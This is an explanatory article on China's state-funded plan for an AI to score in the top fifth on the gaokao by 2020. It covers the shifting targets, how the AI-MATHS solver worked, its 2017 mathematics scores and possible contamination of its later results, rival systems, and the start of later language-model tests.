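# China's 863 Program plan for an AI to reach top-university scores on the gaokao by 2020

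## What did the project promise, and by when?

In 2015 a Chinese state research fund, the 863 Program, began paying for a computer system that would answer school exam questions as a person does. The speech-technology company iFlytek led the work, with more than 30 universities and research institutes. That December iFlytek's chief executive, Liu Qingfeng, announced that the system would take the gaokao, China's national college entrance exam, in 2020 and beat 80% of the students. Other versions of the goal circulated before and after his announcement, and the hardest was much harder to meet than the easiest.

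### The exam and the first-tier line

Chinese school-leavers sit the gaokao each June, and their total score largely decides which university will take them. About 9 million people a year sat it in the mid-2010s, according to *Man vs machine*, a China Daily story by Cheng Yingqi (2015). The maximum score is 750 points in most provinces, though the University of Leeds's guide for Chinese applicants lists exceptions such as Shanghai (660) and Hainan (900). Chinese, mathematics and a foreign language are usually worth 150 points each, and a combined paper is worth the other 300. In the 2010s most candidates chose either the liberal-arts stream, whose combined paper covered history, politics and geography, or the science stream, whose combined paper covered physics, chemistry and biology.

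Candidates in different places also answered different questions. Beijing set its own papers, while at least ten regions, including Chongqing and Liaoning, shared one national set in 2017, according to *2017年全国2卷高考英语试题及答案* from the admissions site Youzy (优志愿). Shanghai and Zhejiang were already replacing the fixed streams with optional subjects, a reform that the British Council says began with students who entered university in 2017. A gaokao score therefore means little unless the province, year and stream are also given.

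The first-tier line (*yiben*) is the minimum total score for admission to the top group of universities. Each province sets its own every year. In answers published by Kankanews (看看新闻, 2017), Shanghai's exam authority said of admission lines in general that officials rank candidates by score and set the line according to the number of places. The lines vary widely between provinces. In 2017 the liberal-arts line was 463 in Qinghai and 525 in Chongqing, according to the University of Jinan's (济南大学) *省外2017年普通文理本科一批录取情况*. Beijing's lines were 555 for liberal arts and 537 for science, according to the admissions table of Xi'an Jiaotong-Liverpool University (西交利物浦大学).

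No score in one subject can reach a line of that kind. A Beijing liberal-arts candidate with a perfect 150 in mathematics still needs 405 of the 600 points in the other papers, or 67.5%, to reach the line of 555. A mathematics score alone can only be compared with the line as a proportion. The line is 74% of the 750 total, and 74% of 150 is 111. A system that scored 111 in mathematics would be on pace for the line only if it could do as well at essays and history, and nobody knew whether it could.

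### The 863 Program and iFlytek

The 863 Program is named after its founding date, March 1986. Four scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, had urged the government to keep up with strategic technology abroad, according to *科大讯飞成立18周年 中国AI产业迎来成年礼*, a Huanqiu (环球网) article for iFlytek's eighteenth anniversary. Deng Xiaoping endorsed the idea. The programme funded work in fields such as biotechnology, space, lasers, automation and energy, with artificial intelligence at first classed under automation.

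iFlytek dates from 1999. It has its headquarters in Hefei, and its shares trade in Shenzhen. In its annual report for 2019, iFlytek (科大讯飞, 2020) gave its core technologies as speech and language, natural language understanding, and machine learning and reasoning. Its role in the exam project appears most plainly in a document for investors, a feasibility report on a planned share issue, which iFlytek (科大讯飞) published as *非公开发行股票募集资金运用可行性分析报告* (2015). There the company described itself as overall lead of the 863 project on human-like intelligence. It named Tsinghua, Peking and Fudan universities, the Harbin Institute of Technology and two institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences among its partners, and claimed that the consortium held over 60% of the country's AI experts. The aim, in this telling, was a question-answering robot that could *eventually* pass the gaokao. iFlytek gave no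 year and no score.

iFlytek planned to raise up to 2.15 billion yuan from the share issue, most of it for classroom products and online teaching. This gave the company a commercial reason to talk about machines that do well at school, so the more ambitious versions of the goal call for some caution.

### The official target

The official terms are in the 863 Program (863计划) guide for 2015 project applications (the "2015 call"). Section 2.2, under the heading of big data, lists the project as "Key technologies and systems for human-like intelligence based on big data". Applicants were to build a prototype that answers questions as a person would, and to demonstrate a question-answering service for schools. The prototype's combined test result had to fall within the top 20% of secondary-school students. The project was to run for three years.

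The call divides the work into six research directions:

1. The first covers a very large store of knowledge, including a knowledge graph (facts held as entities and the relations between them), and the retrieval of answers to questions that test memory.
2. The second concerns understanding and reasoning: new deep-learning algorithms, word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words) and logical inference over large knowledge bases.
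3. The third deals with questions that require a solver to connect several facts, which means searching many sources, ranking candidate answers by confidence and drawing inferences.
4. The fourth is for language questions, where the system must represent the meaning of a complex question, check possible answers against several sources and compose a reply.
5. The fifth is elementary mathematics, from extracting the key quantities in a problem to planning a solution, proving theorems in geometry and writing out the steps in a human-like way.
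6. The sixth joins the other five into one system, adds the reading of exam papers and speech technology for listening and speaking, and includes a scheme for measuring the system's knowledge and ability.

Neither the gaokao nor the year 2020 appears in section 2.2. The comparison group is secondary-school students in general, not just the final-year students who take the gaokao, and the call does not specify which test the AI and the students would take. Under the sixth direction, the researchers were also to devise the measures of ability and the tools for applying them. A team could therefore have met the official target on a test it had partly designed itself, without using any gaokao questions.

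Liu Yuanyuan's *阅卷机器人* (刘, 2016), a *Science and Technology Daily* article on exam-marking robots, links this text to the robot in the newspapers. It gives the project's title in the same words as section 2.2 and names iFlytek as the project's leader. It describes the goal as a robot able to sit the gaokao and win a university place, again with no date. The marking software, which learned to grade essays from a small sample that teachers had already scored, was an interim product of the same project.

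### Why some accounts say 2014 and others 2015

Reports give different start dates for the project because iFlytek was running two efforts with overlapping aims. One was its own "Super Brain" plan (also called "Hyper Brain" in English-language reports), which began in 2014 according to iFlytek's share-issue report. The same report budgets about 352 million yuan for the plan's next stage. The other was the state project, which the ministry approved in 2015 according to Li Qianwei (李, 2016), reporting for the news agency Xinhua. By late April of that year, iFlytek was telling investors that it had taken on the work.

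The share-issue report treats the 863 project and iFlytek's programme as separate, but journalists soon merged them. Li wrote of a national 863 "Super Brain plan", and Cheng Keqiao (2018) described the 863 project as part of iFlytek's programme in *iFLYTEK*, an article for a Chongqing news site.

The call probably dates from early 2014, despite the "2015" in its title. Another section required young scientists to be no older than 35, defined as born after 1 January 1979, which fits 2014. Their first applications were due on 20 March. If the project was approved in 2015, its official three-year term would have ended in 2018, two years before its well-known 2020 target.

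### The public versions of the goal

The 2020 date came from iFlytek's annual product launch in Beijing on 21 December 2015. Cheng Yingqi reported a plan for the AI to take the gaokao in 2020 and beat 80% of students, which Liu Qingfeng equated with a place at a key university. This matches the top 20% in the call, but the test is now the entrance exam. Xinhua's *Putting China's AI to the gaokao test* (2015), which covered the same event, gives Liu's goal as entry to first-class universities "in three to five years", or between the end of 2018 and the end of 2020.

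In May 2016 a different company, Zhunxingyunxue Technology of Chengdu, gave a bolder schedule. It had won the bid for the mathematics part of the project in 2015, and its system later became known as AI-MATHS. Li and China Daily's *Robot to sit the national college entrance exam in 2017* (2016) both reported that a robot would take three papers in June 2017 (Chinese, mathematics and combined liberal arts) and aim for a first-tier score. In 2020 it would try to qualify for Peking University or Tsinghua University.

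Both halves of that schedule are hard to measure. The plan left out the foreign language, so the three remaining papers carry 600 points. To reach the Beijing line of 555, the robot would have needed 92.5% of the marks. If the line were scaled down in proportion, it would have needed 444. It is unclear from either report which was meant. The Chengdu company's chief executive, Lin Hui, told Xinhua he was confident that the robot would make the first tier in mathematics, but the admission system does not recognise a first-tier result in a single subject. He had some evidence for his confidence, since the robot had already scored 115 in trials on recent Beijing mathematics papers.

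The 2020 half is a far harder target than Liu's, because it moves from the top fifth of candidates to about the top thousandth. Xu reported in *What does it take to get into China's top universities?* that 0.91% of Beijing's candidates entered Peking or Tsinghua in 2017, and that the share in most other provinces was about 0.1% or less. The press got the 2020 target from the contractor for one subject, and iFlytek's later statements do not repeat it. According to Ma (2016) in *China says 'aye' to AI*, the company was still aiming in September 2016 to beat 80% of students in 2020. Two years later, iFlytek's regional manager Lou Chao told Cheng Keqiao that the goal was to pass the admission scores of top-tier universities by 2020.

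| Source | Date | Target | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 863 Program, 2015 call | Probably early 2014 | Combined test result in the top 20% of secondary-school students | Three-year term |
| iFlytek, share-issue report | April 2015 | Eventually pass the gaokao | None |
| Cheng Yingqi, on Liu's announcement | December 2015 | Beat 80% of students in the gaokao | 2020 |
| Xinhua, quoting Liu | December 2015 | Enter first-class universities | Three to five years |
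| Li; China Daily | May 2016 | First-tier score in Chinese, mathematics and combined liberal arts | June 2017 |
| Li; China Daily | May 2016 | Qualify for Peking or Tsinghua | 2020 |
| Cheng Keqiao, on Lou's account | August 2018 | Pass top-tier admission scores | 2020 |

Liu's December 2015 version has the best claim to be the project's forecast. Liu headed the lead organisation and made the forecast in public, it has a year and a threshold, and iFlytek stood by it. However, beating 80% of candidates, which is a matter of rank, is only roughly the same as clearing the first-tier line, a score that depends on how many university places a province has to fill.

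### Why an exam?

Liu called the gaokao "the best proof" of a machine's ability to learn and reason. The argument divided intelligence into three layers, which Xinhua set out: computation, perception, and cognition (the ability to think and understand). Liu thought machines had caught up with people on the first two, and that language was the way to reach the third. Hu Yu, another iFlytek executive, illustrated the gap with a sentence about a father who cannot lift his son because "he" is too heavy. A child knows at once that "he" is the son, but machines in 2015 generally did not.

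The 80% threshold was meant to test more than memory. Liu told Cheng Yingqi that a machine with a good memory could easily pass the exam, but that outscoring four students in five would take knowledge management, inference and learning. The reasoning is plausible, though Liu offered no analysis of how many gaokao marks depend on recall. Foreign laboratories had also chosen exams as targets. Japan's Todai Robot project was aiming at the University of Tokyo, and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in the United States had just matched the average American eleventh-grader on geometry questions from the SAT, a college admission test.

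Liu expected mathematics, physics and chemistry to be relatively easy, and essays and history to be hardest. The 2017 plan put the robot in the liberal-arts stream, where essays and history count for much of the total score. Progress on them was modest. In September 2016 Hu compared the system's reading comprehension to that of a six-year-old. In Ma's example, a story about a duck catching fish, the machine could fill in missing words and identify the duck as the main character.

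### The planned exam conditions

The Chengdu team said its robot would take the exam in June 2017 in a closed room with no internet connection, watched by proctors and a notary. Staff would load an electronic copy of the paper when the exam began. The system would compute its answers on a local server and print them, starting and stopping at the same time as the human candidates.

These rules would have dealt with the most obvious ways to cheat. A system that receives an unseen paper when the exam starts cannot have stored the answers, and without a connection it cannot look them up or pass questions to a person outside. The electronic copy did make the task easier, because the system did not have to read a printed page, a skill the 2015 call had included under its sixth direction.

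Fu Hongguang, who led the mathematics research, told Li that the robot, unlike the study devices then on sale, would not draw on a bank of stored questions. It would have to reason from knowledge, including facts that exam papers don't supply. Fu gave the example of an old Chinese puzzle that states the total number of heads and legs in a cage of chickens and rabbits and asks how many of each animal there are. The algebra is simple, but the solver must already know how many legs a chicken has.

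## How did the mathematics system solve exam questions?

AI-MATHS turned each exam question into a list of exact mathematical statements, then applied stored theorems and ordinary algebra to them until it reached an answer. *Robot for Mathematics College Entrance Examination* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the fullest account of the system, which it calls RMCEE. Most of the group worked at the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu. The machine consisted of 11 servers in a tall black box, according to AFP's *AI gets so-so grade in Chinese university entrance exam* (2017).

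Programs that prove geometry theorems were decades old by then. Wen-Tsun Wu's method, from the 1970s, turns a theorem into polynomial equations and eliminates variables until the result follows. The method is powerful, but a person can hardly follow the algebra it produces. This is a drawback in the gaokao because worked-solution questions, which carry 80 of the 150 marks on the Beijing mathematics paper, are marked on the written steps as well as the final answer. Two of the system's developers, Jingzhong Zhang and Hongguang Fu, had already worked on producing readable geometry proofs and readable trigonometric simplifications, respectively. Their new system had to accept a question in ordinary Chinese and write out a solution that a teacher could mark.

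### The input

The system received each question as Chinese text for the wording, LaTeX (a typesetting notation) for the formulas, and XML (a format of labelled data fields) for the figures. It therefore never had to interpret a printed diagram, which is part of the task for students, who often have to see from the drawing which points lie on which lines. The Allen Institute's geometry program, which answered SAT questions, did interpret diagrams. Fu and colleagues do not explain who or what produced the XML.

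### From a sentence to a set of relations

Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the program first divided the text into words and labelled their parts of speech. A statistical model, trained on examples the developers had tagged by hand, then picked out mathematical entities such as "line AB", "plane ABC" or the expression y = ax + b.

The system next matched simple sentences against templates. The developers wrote about 8,000 templates by hand, each linking a phrasing to a mathematical relation. Exam questions also contain long and compound sentences that fit no template exactly. For these, the system made a table of every pair of entities in the sentence and listed the relations each pair could have.

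Fu and colleagues illustrate this with the sentence "The line L intersects the side BC of the triangle ABC at point P". It has four entities (line L, triangle ABC, side BC and point P), which form six pairs. The candidate relations came from the knowledge graph. In the graph, a side is a kind of segment and a segment is a kind of line, so L and BC could have any relation that two lines can have.

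| Pair | Candidate relations | Relation in the final result |
|---|---|---|
| Line L and triangle ABC | L crosses the triangle; L lies outside it | L crosses the triangle |
| Line L and side BC | Crossing; parallel; perpendicular; "faceted" (not defined) | Crossing |
| Line L and point P | P on L; P not on L | P on L |
| Triangle ABC and side BC | BC is an edge | BC is an edge |
| Triangle ABC and point P | P inside; P on the triangle; P outside | P inside |
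| Side BC and point P | P on BC; P not on BC; P is the midpoint | P on BC |

If the system had to pick one relation for each pair, even this short sentence would have 144 possible readings. To reduce that number, the system deleted the less reliable candidates. Fu and colleagues call this step "fuzzy pruning" but do not describe it further.

Two entries in the published result are faulty. The entry for BC and P relates BC to itself, an obvious misprint that the table above corrects. Another entry places P inside the triangle, although P lies on one of the sides and the list of candidates had a separate entry for that. This may also be a mistake in the paper rather than an error by the system. In a running system it would matter, because a rule about interior points could apply to P and produce a false conclusion.

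The developers also checked a reading by trying to solve the question with it. If the solver reached an answer, they took the candidate relation to be correct. This check is too lenient. If the system wrongly took P for the midpoint of BC, for example, many questions would still have an answer, but it would be the wrong one.

Fu and colleagues consider their system's handling of language its main advantage over Japan's Todai Robot, which they claim had no language-processing model. That claim is hard to reconcile with one of the works they cite for the Todai project, which concerns "wide coverage natural language math problem solving".

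### How the developers built the knowledge graph

The developers began the graph by hand, as an outline of school mathematics taken from Chinese textbooks. It had two main classes, algebra and geometry, with subclasses such as sequences, functions, angles and polygons. Each subclass inherited the properties of the class above it. The developers also added lists of synonyms and marked some relations as symmetric, so that "line AB intersects circle O" and "circle O intersects line AB" were treated as equivalent.

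Software then extended the outline using 856 encyclopedia pages, 16,951 other texts from the internet and 3,355 exercises that the team had prepared. This yielded 685 entities and 22,638 triples, each consisting of two entities and the relation between them (such as "segment, is a kind of, line"). Pattern matching found 12,264 of the triples, grammatical analysis 4,753, a neural network 5,535, and reasoning over the graph the last 86.

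### From relations to an answer

The system then rewrote its list of relations in first-order predicate logic, a formal language for statements about objects and how they are related. The solver worked on these statements, so it no longer needed the Chinese text.

The system had about 1,700 rules covering the axioms, definitions and theorems of school mathematics. Each rule had a "when" part and a "then" part. In the rule that defined the midline of a triangle, the "when" part required a triangle, the midpoints of two different sides, and a segment connecting those midpoints. When the solver found all of these among its known facts, it added the fact that the segment was a midline. Other rules could then use that fact to add more.

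The solver applied its rules forwards from the conditions in the question to derive whatever followed. It also worked backwards, reducing what the question asked for to simpler goals, as a student finding the area of a triangle might look for a base and a height. Maple, a commercial algebra program, did the simplification and calculation.

With 1,700 rules, a solver can derive many facts that don't help solve the problem, so the developers gave it a library of strategies and a set of about 300 solution patterns. The strategies included drawing an extra line, introducing a variable, trying proof by contradiction and splitting an expression into parts. To create the patterns, the team ran the solver on thousands of problems, extracted fragments of the successful solutions, and joined them into longer sequences with an algorithm that biologists use to assemble DNA from short overlapping pieces.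 When a new question matched a pattern, the system could write out readable steps. Otherwise it kept calculating and applying rules until it met a stopping condition.

In 2016 Fu said that the system would not rely on a bank of stored questions. The design partly fits that description, because its patterns are general sequences of steps rather than stored answers. But the patterns came from problems the solver had already processed, so it would presumably do best on similar questions.

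### A worked example: the largest triangle in an ellipse

One of the paper's examples uses the ellipse x²/4 + y²/3 = 1, whose left vertex is A = (−2, 0). Points B and D lie on the ellipse, and triangle ABD has a right angle at A. The problem is to find the triangle's largest possible area.

A student might begin by giving line AB the slope k, so that its equation is y = k(x + 2). Putting this into the equation of the ellipse gives

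(x + 2)[3(x − 2) + 4k²(x + 2)] = 0.

The root x = −2 is A itself. The other root is B, where x + 2 = 12/(3 + 4k²), and so

AB = 12√(1 + k²) / (3 + 4k²).

AD is perpendicular to AB, which makes its slope −1/k. Replacing k with −1/k in the formula for AB gives

AD = 12|k|√(1 + k²) / (4 + 3k²).

The area S is half the product of the two lengths:

S = 72|k|(1 + k²) / [(3 + 4k²)(4 + 3k²)].

The denominator equals 12(1 + k²)² + k². Dividing top and bottom by k², and writing u for |k| + 1/|k|, leaves

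S = 72u / (12u² + 1) = 72 / (12u + 1/u).

u is at least 2, and 12u + 1/u increases with u over that range. The area is therefore largest when u = 2, which happens when k is 1 or −1. The maximum area is 72/24.5 = 144/49, or about 2.94.

AI-MATHS reached the same answer in 26 numbered steps and, for most of its deductions, cited the earlier steps they relied on. It found the coordinates of A, wrote equations for AB and AD, and named the coordinates of B and D. It then wrote down that both points lie on the ellipse, along with the lengths of the two sides. Some of this is laborious. Steps 18 to 20 only get from "right triangle with its vertex at A" to "AD is perpendicular to AB". Steps 21 to 24 name the area v₀ and express it as half the product of the sides, and step 25 adds that the two slopes multiply to −1.

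Step 26 gives the maximum area as 144/49 and cites ten of the earlier steps. By then the system had six unknowns (two slopes and four coordinates) and five equations connecting them, so one quantity was still free to vary. Nearly all the difficult reasoning in the student's solution, from the substitution to the argument about u, falls between steps 25 and 26 and is not shown. Presumably Maple carried out this part. Fu and colleagues say only that the system solved the problem efficiently by selecting equations it had already established.

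The answer is correct and the steps are readable, but the solution gives no reason why a larger triangle can't exist. The claim of human-like solutions therefore holds for how the problem is set up, but not for its hardest part.

### How much did the system learn?

Lin Hui, the Chengdu company's chief executive, told Li in 2016 that an AI could work through tens of thousands of questions a day and find patterns that people cannot see. The system's practice material consisted of about 12,000 questions from hundreds of practice exams, according to Caixin Global's *China's Brightest at College Entrance Exams Get Tough New Competition* (2017). This is roughly in line with the 500 or so real and mock papers that Fu and colleagues report.

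The 2019 paper suggests that people did more of the work than Lin's remark implies. They wrote the templates and the core of the knowledge graph, tagged the examples for the entity model, and apparently coded the rules one by one. The system acquired the 300 solution patterns and most of the graph's triples automatically. Fu and colleagues list deep learning as a component of the reasoning model, but they specify only one neural network, which extracted triples from text.

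### Where the design breaks

The system did best on questions worded entirely in mathematical terms. Chen's *Robot scores in China's national maths exam* gives an example from June 2017: for which real numbers a does (1 − i)(a + i) lie in the second quadrant of the complex plane? The product is (a + 1) + (1 − a)i. A point in the second quadrant has a negative real part and a positive imaginary part, so a must be less than −1. "Complex number", "real number" and "quadrant" each have one exact meaning, and AI-MATHS answered correctly.

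Ordinary words caused much more trouble. In a March 2017 trial, the system may have stumbled on "investment" and "wealth management" in question 18, Yicai Global reported. Lin said there had been no time to train it on practical problems, so it could only guess at what such words meant. To fix this, the company gave it more questions, including practical ones. Three months later it scored zero on a question because, Lin told reporters, it had trouble with the words "students" and "teachers". Adding vocabulary after each failure would help with later questions about investments, but not with questions about other unfamiliar subjects.

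Knowing the words in a question would not always have been enough to solve it. Fu's puzzle about chickens and rabbits reduces to the equations c + r = h and 2c + 4r = f (for c chickens and r rabbits with h heads and f legs). The second equation requires knowing that a chicken has two legs and a rabbit four, which a graph built from mathematics textbooks might not include. A developer could add these facts by hand if someone foresaw the question. Fu and colleagues left such problems to further research.

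Word problems with complicated settings remained difficult for other teams too. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2023) noted that automatic solvers still interpreted them with low accuracy. Their own method used a store of common-sense knowledge, but it covered only one type of probability question and described each question by seven kinds of parameter chosen for that type.

The other gaokao subjects were harder for a computer. The mathematics system's developers said that about 800 entities and relations, 1,700 rules and 300 patterns covered nearly everything in the school mathematics textbooks. History is too broad for a list of that size, and a program like Maple can't judge whether an essay is good. According to Fu and colleagues, the state project also included Chinese, history and geography, but the work they cite on those subjects used quite different methods, such as neural networks to generate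 an essay from a topic and information retrieval to answer multiple-choice history questions. A better mathematics solver would therefore have helped little with the exams that Liu Qingfeng had expected to be hardest.

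## What did the systems score, and was the goal met by 2020?

In June 2017 the project's mathematics system, AI-MATHS, scored 105 out of 150 on a Beijing gaokao paper, close to the student average. Mathematics is one of the exam's four papers, and no scores are known for the other three. Liu Qingfeng had said the AI would beat 80% of candidates in 2020, but there is no known record of a system taking the full exam that year.

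### The match against a school class

AI-MATHS first competed against students in early 2017, at Shishi Tianfu High School in Chengdu. It took the same two-hour mathematics test as 43 final-year pupils from a liberal-arts class. Yicai Global reported in mid-March that the class averaged 106 and AI-MATHS scored 93. Huang's China Daily report, *Machine passes gaokao math test* (2017), dates the test to February and gives the pass mark as 90.

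The class's teacher, Jiang Kui, pointed out that 93 was higher than the average mark of Sichuan's liberal-arts candidates in the previous year's gaokao. But Jiang also thought the test was easier than a typical paper, and had expected the class to average about 110. One pupil, She Yujia, scored 135.

Lin Hui said the developers had expected a score between 90 and 110, a modest estimate given that Li had reported 115 in trials on recent Beijing papers ten months earlier. The developers could study those papers while building the system, but the school's test was presumably new to them. The practical questions about money, which the system could not interpret, may explain another part of the difference.

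### The test of 7 June 2017

AI-MATHS took only mathematics, one of the three subjects planned for June 2017. It started after the human candidates had finished, in a Chengdu technology park on 7 June. It scored 105 on Beijing's liberal-arts paper in 22 minutes and then 100 on national paper II in 10 minutes, compared with the two hours students have for each paper.

PR Newswire's press release *Chinese Robot Challenged CEE Math Papers and Scored 105 Points at Best* (2017) gives the fullest description of the test conditions. The machine worked alone and offline under supervision, largely as planned, and teachers marked its answers. Chen reported that the supervisors were government inspectors. According to AFP, a big screen showed the questions and the machine's answers while three people kept score.

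These precautions were reasonable, but they did not make the test independent. Neither AFP nor the release names the markers or mentions the notary that the company had promised in 2016. The release came from the Chengdu High-tech Industrial Development Zone, where the company is based, which had an interest in good publicity. The late start also weakened the test slightly, because exam questions can circulate once candidates leave the hall. There is no sign that anyone gave the system early help, and a rigged score would probably have been higher than 105.

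The release calls the Beijing paper a "mock examination", which is probably a loose translation. A mock exam would make the result much less interesting, but the release begins by saying that the system tackled the questions of the 2017 exam, and AFP, Huang, and Fu and colleagues all describe the paper as the real one.

According to the release, AI-MATHS finished "multiple examination papers in two hours", and the headline gives 105 as its best score. But the two papers with known results took only 32 minutes in total. If the system completed others that afternoon, nobody seems to have published the scores, and none was higher than 105.

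The sources also give different human averages. AFP gives 109, but that was the average for Beijing's liberal-arts candidates in 2016. Fu and colleagues give 105.15, without saying which students it covers or where the number comes from. The system therefore scored either four points below average or almost exactly average, and far below the top fifth either way.

The system's score of 105 was also six points below 111, the mathematics equivalent of Beijing's first-tier line. It scored 100 on national paper II, which candidates took in Chongqing, where the line of 525 was equivalent to 105 in mathematics. Lin nevertheless told Huang that the system's 105 was "satisfactory". He hoped for more than 130 the following year.

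### Higher scores on familiar papers

Fu and colleagues later reported higher scores for what appear to be the same two exam papers. Their 2019 article lists results for eight liberal-arts mathematics papers they had selected as a training set. The table below groups multiple-choice and fill-in-the-blank questions as short-answer questions.

| Paper | Short-answer points | Worked-solution points | Total out of 150 |
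|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing 2013 | 60 | 46 | 106 |
| Beijing 2014 | 55 | 68 | 123 |
| Beijing 2015 | 55 | 67 | 122 |
| Beijing 2016 | 65 | 53 | 118 |
| Beijing 2017 | 60 | 61 | 121 |
| Shandong 2017 | 65 | 46 | 111 |
| National paper II 2017 | 80 | 36 | 116 |
| Beijing, 22 July 2017 | 60 | 67 | 127 |

The papers appear in the article only as codes, so "Shandong" is an interpretation of "SD". The last paper is probably a practice exam, since the gaokao takes place in June.

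The system scored 121 on the Beijing paper for 2017 and 116 on national paper II. If these are the papers from the Chengdu test, each score had risen by 16 points. A likely reason is contamination, meaning that test questions or their answers were in the material used to build the system. Once the developers had a paper, they could look at every question the system had failed and add the missing word, template or rule. This would raise its score on that paper without necessarily helping it with the next one. The system may also have improved in general, and the scores in the table are not enough to separate the two effects. The June scores are therefore the better guide to how AI-MATHS performed on a new exam in 2017.

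AI-MATHS lost 29 points on the 2017 Beijing paper and 44 on the 2013 paper. A system that had just stored the answers would have scored close to 150, so AI-MATHS evidently had to work out solutions even to questions in its training set, and it often failed.

Most of its failures on national paper II were on worked-solution questions. It earned all 80 points for short answers but only 36 of the other 70. On three of the six worked-solution questions it scored 12, and on the other three it scored nothing. This all-or-nothing pattern suits a program that either finds a chain of rules leading to the answer or stops without one. The gap was smaller on the five Beijing gaokao papers, where the system earned 84% of the short-answer points and 74% of the worked-solution points. (Those percentages assume 70 points for short answers. The column headings in the article allow only 65, which would make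 the whole paper worth 145.)

The best evidence of real progress is a score of 123 on a mock exam that iFlytek had kept secret. If the developers had never seen the questions, contamination cannot explain the score. The system averaged 118 on the eight training papers, five points lower, so either the mock exam was fairly easy or familiarity with a paper helped less than the 16-point rises suggest. Fu and colleagues give no date for the mock exam and no student scores for comparison. iFlytek was also not a neutral examiner, because it led the project that the system was part of.

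### Aidam, a commercial rival

Aidam, a program from the education company Xueba Jun (called "Haster Learner" in some English reports), did much better than AI-MATHS on 7 June. It competed in Beijing against six people who had once come top in the liberal-arts gaokao. The six worked in three groups, which scored 146, 140 and 119, according to TMTPost's *Top “Gaokao" Scorers Outperformed AI Robots In Round One Math Exam*. Aidam scored 134, beating one of the groups. Duo Ligang, a member of that group and Xinjiang's top liberal-arts scorer in 2015, admitted that they had made some calculation mistakes.

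According to RADII's *Robots Sit in on Gaokao, China’s National College Entrance Exam*, Aidam took 9 minutes and 47 seconds, and its operators reportedly had to slow it by a factor of up to six to make the contest more realistic.

A score of 134 is 25 points above the Beijing average for 2016, and would probably have put a candidate in the top fifth for mathematics. If the contest was fair, a Chinese program had reached the promised level in one subject three years before the deadline. However, the contest's conditions are less clear than those in Chengdu. TMTPost reports that it used a standard gaokao mathematics paper and the usual marking criteria, but does not identify the paper or the markers. It also reports that AI-MATHS worked without the internet, but does not say whether Aidam did.

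Xueba Jun also had a very large stock of questions. By its own figures, it had solved more than 10 billion of them for 70 million users by May 2015, so some of the exam questions could easily have had close matches in its records, even if the paper itself was new. Aidam's 29-point lead over AI-MATHS could reflect better reasoning, more stored examples or an easier paper.

The two programs worked similarly. Chen Ruifeng, Xueba Jun's chief scientist, said that Aidam translated a question into formal language, looked up the relevant knowledge, reasoned to a solution and turned the result back into ordinary language. Translating the question into formal language was the hardest step, especially for practical problems. Aidam was Xueba Jun's own product, so its score does not count towards the state project's goal.

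### The other subjects

The state project covered only Chinese, mathematics, history and geography, so it could not produce a full gaokao score, which also includes politics and a foreign language. Perfect marks in all four subjects would total about 500 points, below the 2017 first-tier lines in Beijing (555) and Chongqing (525). To beat 80% of candidates on total score, iFlytek would have had to add the missing subjects or compare the machine with students on only part of the exam.

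No gaokao marks are known for the project's work on Chinese, history or geography, and Fu and colleagues quote none. The timetable for these subjects had slipped by June 2017, when TMTPost reported that iFlytek was developing a robot to take them in the 2019 gaokao, two years later than the Chengdu company had announced.

In August 2018 iFlytek was still planning to buy basic humanities material in the form of collections of exam questions. In a reply to the securities regulator's questions about a new share issue, iFlytek listed them as part of 75 million yuan for data to support language and reasoning research over three years. The rest was for multilingual text, customer-service conversations and legal documents. iFlytek did not explain in the reply what the exam questions were for, and they would have been as useful for marking or tutoring as for training a machine to take the exam.

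iFlytek did have a striking result in another national exam. In November 2017 it announced that a robot had passed the written part of China's medical licensing examination with 456 points, 96 more than it needed, according to China Daily's *Chinese robot becomes world's first machine to pass medical exam* (2017). The score ranked in the top 4% of 530,000 candidates, Cheng Keqiao reported, which is well inside the top 20% that the 2015 call had asked for. But the call's comparison was with secondary-school students, and a licensing exam leans heavily on specialist knowledge. The medical result says little about whether iFlytek's software could write a Chinese essay.

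### From 2018 to 2020

According to TMTPost, the science ministry formally launched the project on 21 July 2015, so its three-year term probably ended in July 2018. Chinese state research projects normally finish with an acceptance review, in which experts compare the results with the original terms. No published review of this project is known, so it is unclear whether officials considered the top-20% requirement met, or what test they used to decide.

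iFlytek's Lou Chao was still repeating the 2020 goal in August 2018, after that term had ended. The only gaokao results in Cheng Keqiao's article about it are the 105 and 100 from the previous year. Japan's Todai Robot project had a similar goal. Li reported in 2016 that the robot was supposed to enter the University of Tokyo in 2020, but according to Fu and colleagues, the project ended in 2016.

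China's state funding had meanwhile moved to the National Key R&D Program, which kept "human-like intelligence" as a research heading but did not require a machine that could compete with students. Its 2017 call for cloud computing and big data required 92% accuracy in understanding Chinese, and acceptable answers to 92% of questions in Chinese. For 2018, the science ministry (科技部, 2017) wanted an online study assistant that could converse with learners and answer their questions with 90% accuracy. These targets are easier to check than a rank among students, but they mean little unless the difficulty of the questions is also fixed. The mathematics research continued under the new programme, and Fu and colleagues acknowledge its funding in their 2019 article.

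iFlytek's annual report for 2020 (科大讯飞, 2021) reviews the year's technical achievements at some length but does not mention a gaokao sitting or score. The achievements it lists include first place in HotpotQA, a reading test that requires several steps of reasoning, and in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, as well as wins in contests for recognising handwritten formulas and finding grammatical errors in Chinese. The report defines the Super Brain plan in terms of language understanding, reasoning and self-directed learning, without specifying an exam or a date.

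iFlytek's sales of education products and services nevertheless rose by 71% in 2020, to about 4 billion yuan. One product was a learning device that automatically marked pupils' written answers in Chinese, mathematics and English. Marking such answers is related to the skill Liu had promised, but it is a different task from producing them under exam conditions.

iFlytek may have tested a system privately or dropped the plan without a test, so the missing gaokao result does not prove that a system was tested and fell short. The highest known mathematics score for the project's own system is still the 127 on one of its training papers.

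## When did AI reach the promised scores?

Large language models (neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce it) first scored above a first-tier admission line in June 2024, though only in some provinces. In June 2025, at least one model beat Shandong's line by more than 120 points, which would put a candidate well inside the top fifth. The first strong claim that a model had scored high enough for Peking or Tsinghua University came in June 2026.

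### What a fair test needs

A fair test covers every paper a candidate takes, because a high score in one subject can hide a low score in another. The papers should be newer than the model, so that it can't have seen the questions in training, as may have happened with AI-MATHS's later scores. The model should work without the internet, since answers to the gaokao appear online soon after the exam. It should get the same figures as the students, and experienced teachers should mark its written answers without knowing that a machine produced them. Its total should be compared with the first-tier line for the same province and year.

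In the main tests of 2024 and 2025, every model automatically received the full 30 points for English listening. Subtracting those points gives a stricter total.

### Past papers, 2022 and 2023

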